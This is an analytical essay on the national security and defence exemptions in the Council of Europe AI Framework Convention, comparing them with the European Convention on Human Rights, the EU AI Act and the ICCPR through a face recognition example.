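Human rights treaties usually treat national security as a reason for limiting certain rights. The Croatian legal scholar Marko Jurić (2024), in *Legal regulation on the use of artificial intelligence for national security purposes*, describes how this works under the European Convention on Human Rights. When someone complains of state spying, the Strasbourg court first asks whether the state interfered with a protected right, such as privacy. If it did, the court checks whether a law allowed the interference, whether it served a legitimate aim and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. National security is a legitimate aim, but the government can still lose if the law was too vague or the surveillance went further than necessary.

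Under Article 3(2) of the AI Convention, a Party need not apply the treaty at all to AI activities related to protecting its national security, so nobody can use the treaty to ask whether such an activity was necessary or proportionate.

The Conference of INGOs (CINGO), the Council of Europe body that represents international non-governmental organisations, objected early, in its September 2023 position paper *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*. CINGO accepted that the Strasbourg court gives national authorities some latitude in weighing security against rights, but pointed out that this has never amounted to a blanket exception. It also anticipated the reply that the European Convention on Human Rights would apply anyway. That convention does not bind Mexico, the United States, Canada, Japan or Israel, which took part in the talks, so it would not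 help people there. CINGO proposed that the AI Convention either leave national security unmentioned, so that national courts would weigh it under existing treaties, or allow limits on security grounds only if they were lawful, necessary and proportionate.

Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reports a further argument that CINGO made to the Parliamentary Assembly the following spring. CINGO saw no justification for exempting security from this treaty alone, because the treaty creates no new rights and only adapts existing ones to AI. Defenders of the exemption can reply from the same premise that leaving an activity out of the treaty takes no rights away. The disagreement is then over how much the treaty's procedures would have added.

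### What the Assembly would have changed

The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights also asked for any exemption to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe put this idea into treaty language in its Opinion 303, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). Its amendment would have merged the two clauses into one.

| | Adopted text | Assembly's proposal |
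|---|---|---|
| What a Party may do | Leave the activity out of the Convention | Restrict how the Convention's provisions apply |
| Security activities covered | Those "related to the protection of" national security | Those "necessary to protect" national security |
| Human rights law and democratic institutions | An "understanding" that the activity respects them | A condition that it does |
| National defence | Outside the Convention altogether | Same conditions as national security |

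The change from "related to" to "necessary" would probably have mattered most. An intelligence service that uses AI to rank job applicants could argue that recruitment is related to national security, but it would find it much harder to argue that ignoring the Convention's rules on discrimination was necessary to protect the country.

Ævarsdóttir would have compromised over companies but rejected a full exemption for security. She pointed to the amended version of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which covers data processing for national security but allows exceptions. The drafters therefore had a model from their own organisation.

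Her amendment also had weaknesses. She based it on one of the options in the December 2023 draft but removed the word "essential" before "national security interests", which made it looser in that respect. It also didn't say who would decide what was necessary, so governments would have judged this for themselves in the first instance.

They would at least have had a standard to meet, and other Parties could have asked about it. Under the adopted text, a Party does not have to declare that it is using the exemption, and as Ævarsdóttir noted, the reporting duty in Article 24 does not cover that use. Other governments and the public may never learn how widely a Party relies on the exemption.

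### Is respect for human rights a condition of the exemption?

The "understanding" in Article 3(2) could be a condition of the exemption or a reminder of states' other obligations. If it is a condition, an intelligence programme that violates privacy rights under another treaty loses the exemption, and the state has broken both that treaty and the AI Convention. If it is a reminder, the state has broken only the other treaty.

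Jurić takes the reference to human rights obligations as a reminder that security activities remain subject to the European Convention on Human Rights and similar treaties. Ævarsdóttir likewise thought the reference did not change the nature of the exemption. Babická and Giacomin, of the International Commission of Jurists, discuss the exemption in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, published on the law blog Opinio Juris in November 2024. They call Article 3(2) a blanket exemption that applies whatever type of body carries out the activity, and warn that states may invoke security to avoid their human rights obligations despite the reference.

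The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report partly supports the stricter reading. It states that security activities which interfere with human rights "must be provided for by law" and, where the relevant treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. But it takes these tests from those other treaties, and it is not an authoritative interpretation of the AI Convention. The negotiators had also replaced "if" with "with the understanding that". A lawyer could still argue that the new phrase sets a condition, but the case for reading it as a reminder is stronger.

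### One face recognition system, several users

Suppose a city's police use face recognition on street cameras to look for a robbery suspect, while the country's intelligence service uses the same software to follow a suspected foreign agent.

The Convention applies to the police, and according to the Explanatory Report this normally includes their work on threats to public security. If the police use an AI system, the government must have measures to identify and document its risks and monitor its effects. Where appropriate, these must include testing the system before its first use and after any significant change. The government must also have measures against discrimination, which matter if the system misidentifies some groups more often than others. If the police arrest the wrong man after a false match, he must have an effective way to complain, and where appropriate he should get enough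 information to contest the decision. An independent body must oversee all this.

The government may exempt the intelligence service from all of these duties. If it does, and the service follows the wrong man after the same kind of false match, the AI Convention does not protect him. He still has his rights under national law and, in Europe, under the European Convention on Human Rights, though he may never find out he was a target.

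A terrorism investigation could fall inside or outside the Convention. Police who try to stop a bombing are preventing a crime, which the Convention normally covers, but the government can say that national security is at stake. The treaty does not define national security, and Jurić notes that its meaning depends on each country's law and institutions. The EU's Court of Justice has tried to distinguish national security from public security by the seriousness and nature of the threat. But Plixavra Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, finds the distinction hard to apply, partly because intelligence services and police increasingly work together.

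Police who share software with an intelligence service still have duties under the Convention, because it covers the civilian side of a dual-use system. This may indirectly help people the intelligence service watches, because tests for the police could reveal faults in the shared software, though not mistakes in the service's own list of suspects.

Hiring a private contractor changes neither result. If a company runs the cameras for the police, the same duties apply whatever the government has declared about private actors, although Stoyanova notes that the meaning of "public powers" can be contentious. A contractor working for the intelligence service shares the service's exemption.

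### Would EU law fill the gap?

The EU's AI Act also excludes national security work, whether a public body or a company does it. An intelligence service acting for national security does not have to follow even the Act's bans, such as the ban on building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet.

The Act's exclusion is narrower in one way, since it covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Vogiatzoglou concludes that a system the police also use must comply with the Act. The shared face recognition software would therefore have to meet the Act's requirements, whereas the AI Convention treats the two uses separately and its rules have to apply only to police use.

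EU data protection law may protect people more when companies are involved. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about surveillance of electronic communications, that EU rules still apply when a government makes private companies process data for national security. If the intelligence service had to obtain its images from a shopping centre's cameras, people might be able to use their data protection rights, unless national law had validly restricted them. Jurić expects these rules to be most effective in such cases. They are much less likely to apply if the service collects and analyses the images entirely by itself.

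### Does the defence exclusion follow from the Statute?

If soldiers use the software to guard an army base, the defence exclusion probably puts their work outside the Convention altogether. The drafters borrowed the exclusion from the Council of Europe's Statute, but Babická and Giacomin argue that the Statute did not require such a broad one. In their view, the Statute keeps the Council out of matters such as military spending, weaponry and alliances, but also makes it responsible for protecting human rights. The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to suspend some rights in wartime, which would be unnecessary if that treaty did not apply to defence.

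This is a persuasive answer to the Statute argument. A better reason for leaving out weapons is that other treaties deal with them. The Assembly itself decided in 2023 that states should regulate autonomous weapons through the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. But that reason does not explain why the AI Convention should also exclude a camera that scans civilians as they walk past a base.

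### What can the Strasbourg court do?

Pejčinović Burić made no known statement on the exemption, so its best defence has to come from elsewhere. The exemption leaves all existing human rights law in place, as Article 21 of the AI Convention confirms. All 46 Council of Europe member states must still answer to the European Court of Human Rights, which has long dealt with surveillance and new technology. In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the court held that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technologies has a special responsibility to strike the right balance between their benefits and private life. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), it found that the use of face recognition had interfered with the applicant's right to privacy.

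People rarely know when an intelligence service is watching them, so the court may hear a complaint without proof that the applicant was a target. Under *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), it instead considers whether the surveillance law could affect the applicant and what domestic remedies exist. The court also expects independent oversight of intelligence services and some public scrutiny of that oversight. Jurić calls the European Convention on Human Rights "a very adequate tool" for the problems that AI raises in this field. On this view, a second treaty on intelligence work would add little.

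The reply is strong on rights but weaker on prevention. When Jurić wrote in 2024, the court had not decided any case about AI and national security. Babická and Giacomin point out that it has given governments more latitude in some security cases than in others. Someone also has to bring a complaint, normally after trying the national courts. If the court finds a violation, the state must comply with the judgment and may have to pay compensation. Under *Zakharov*, the court can examine a surveillance law before anyone can prove harm, but it does not test or approve software before use.

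Without the national security exemption, Article 16 of the AI Convention would have required intelligence services to manage risks throughout a system's life, and Article 14 would have required them to keep records that authorised bodies could inspect. Neither article would have forced them to publish their methods. The Explanatory Report allows governments to balance transparency against national security, and to restrict the information they give to affected people for security reasons. A service could have shown its risk assessment to an oversight body while keeping it secret from the public. The need for secrecy therefore does not explain why governments had to exempt national security activities entirely.

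But these duties are loosely worded, and a government could have met many of them with internal guidelines. People may also still get some benefit from them. Stoyanova argues that the AI Convention's principles can guide how human rights law develops, and the Strasbourg court often draws on other Council of Europe treaties. The court could therefore come to expect risk assessments from intelligence services under the European Convention on Human Rights. A government would no doubt answer that it had deliberately kept those services out of the AI Convention.

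Defenders could also say that the exemption was needed to get many states to join. Christopher Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, notes that fewer states tend to ratify human rights treaties with more rigid provisions. This argument fits the private-sector option better than the security exemption, since according to Hoxtell, EU member states, not the United States, insisted on the security exemption.

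### Where the court has no power

The exemption matters most in countries outside the Strasbourg court's reach. Many of them have accepted the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also allows limits on rights for national security only under certain conditions. CINGO was right that the European Convention on Human Rights would not protect people in these countries, but the Covenant still gives many of them some protection in international law. However, the Covenant has no court that can give binding judgments against their governments.

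Without the national security exemption, a government that joined the AI Convention would have needed an independent body to oversee its intelligence service's use of AI, and would have had to report on that use to the other Parties. If Japan ratified the Convention and used the exemption, someone in Osaka whom face recognition had wrongly linked to a foreign agent would depend almost entirely on Japanese law and courts for protection.
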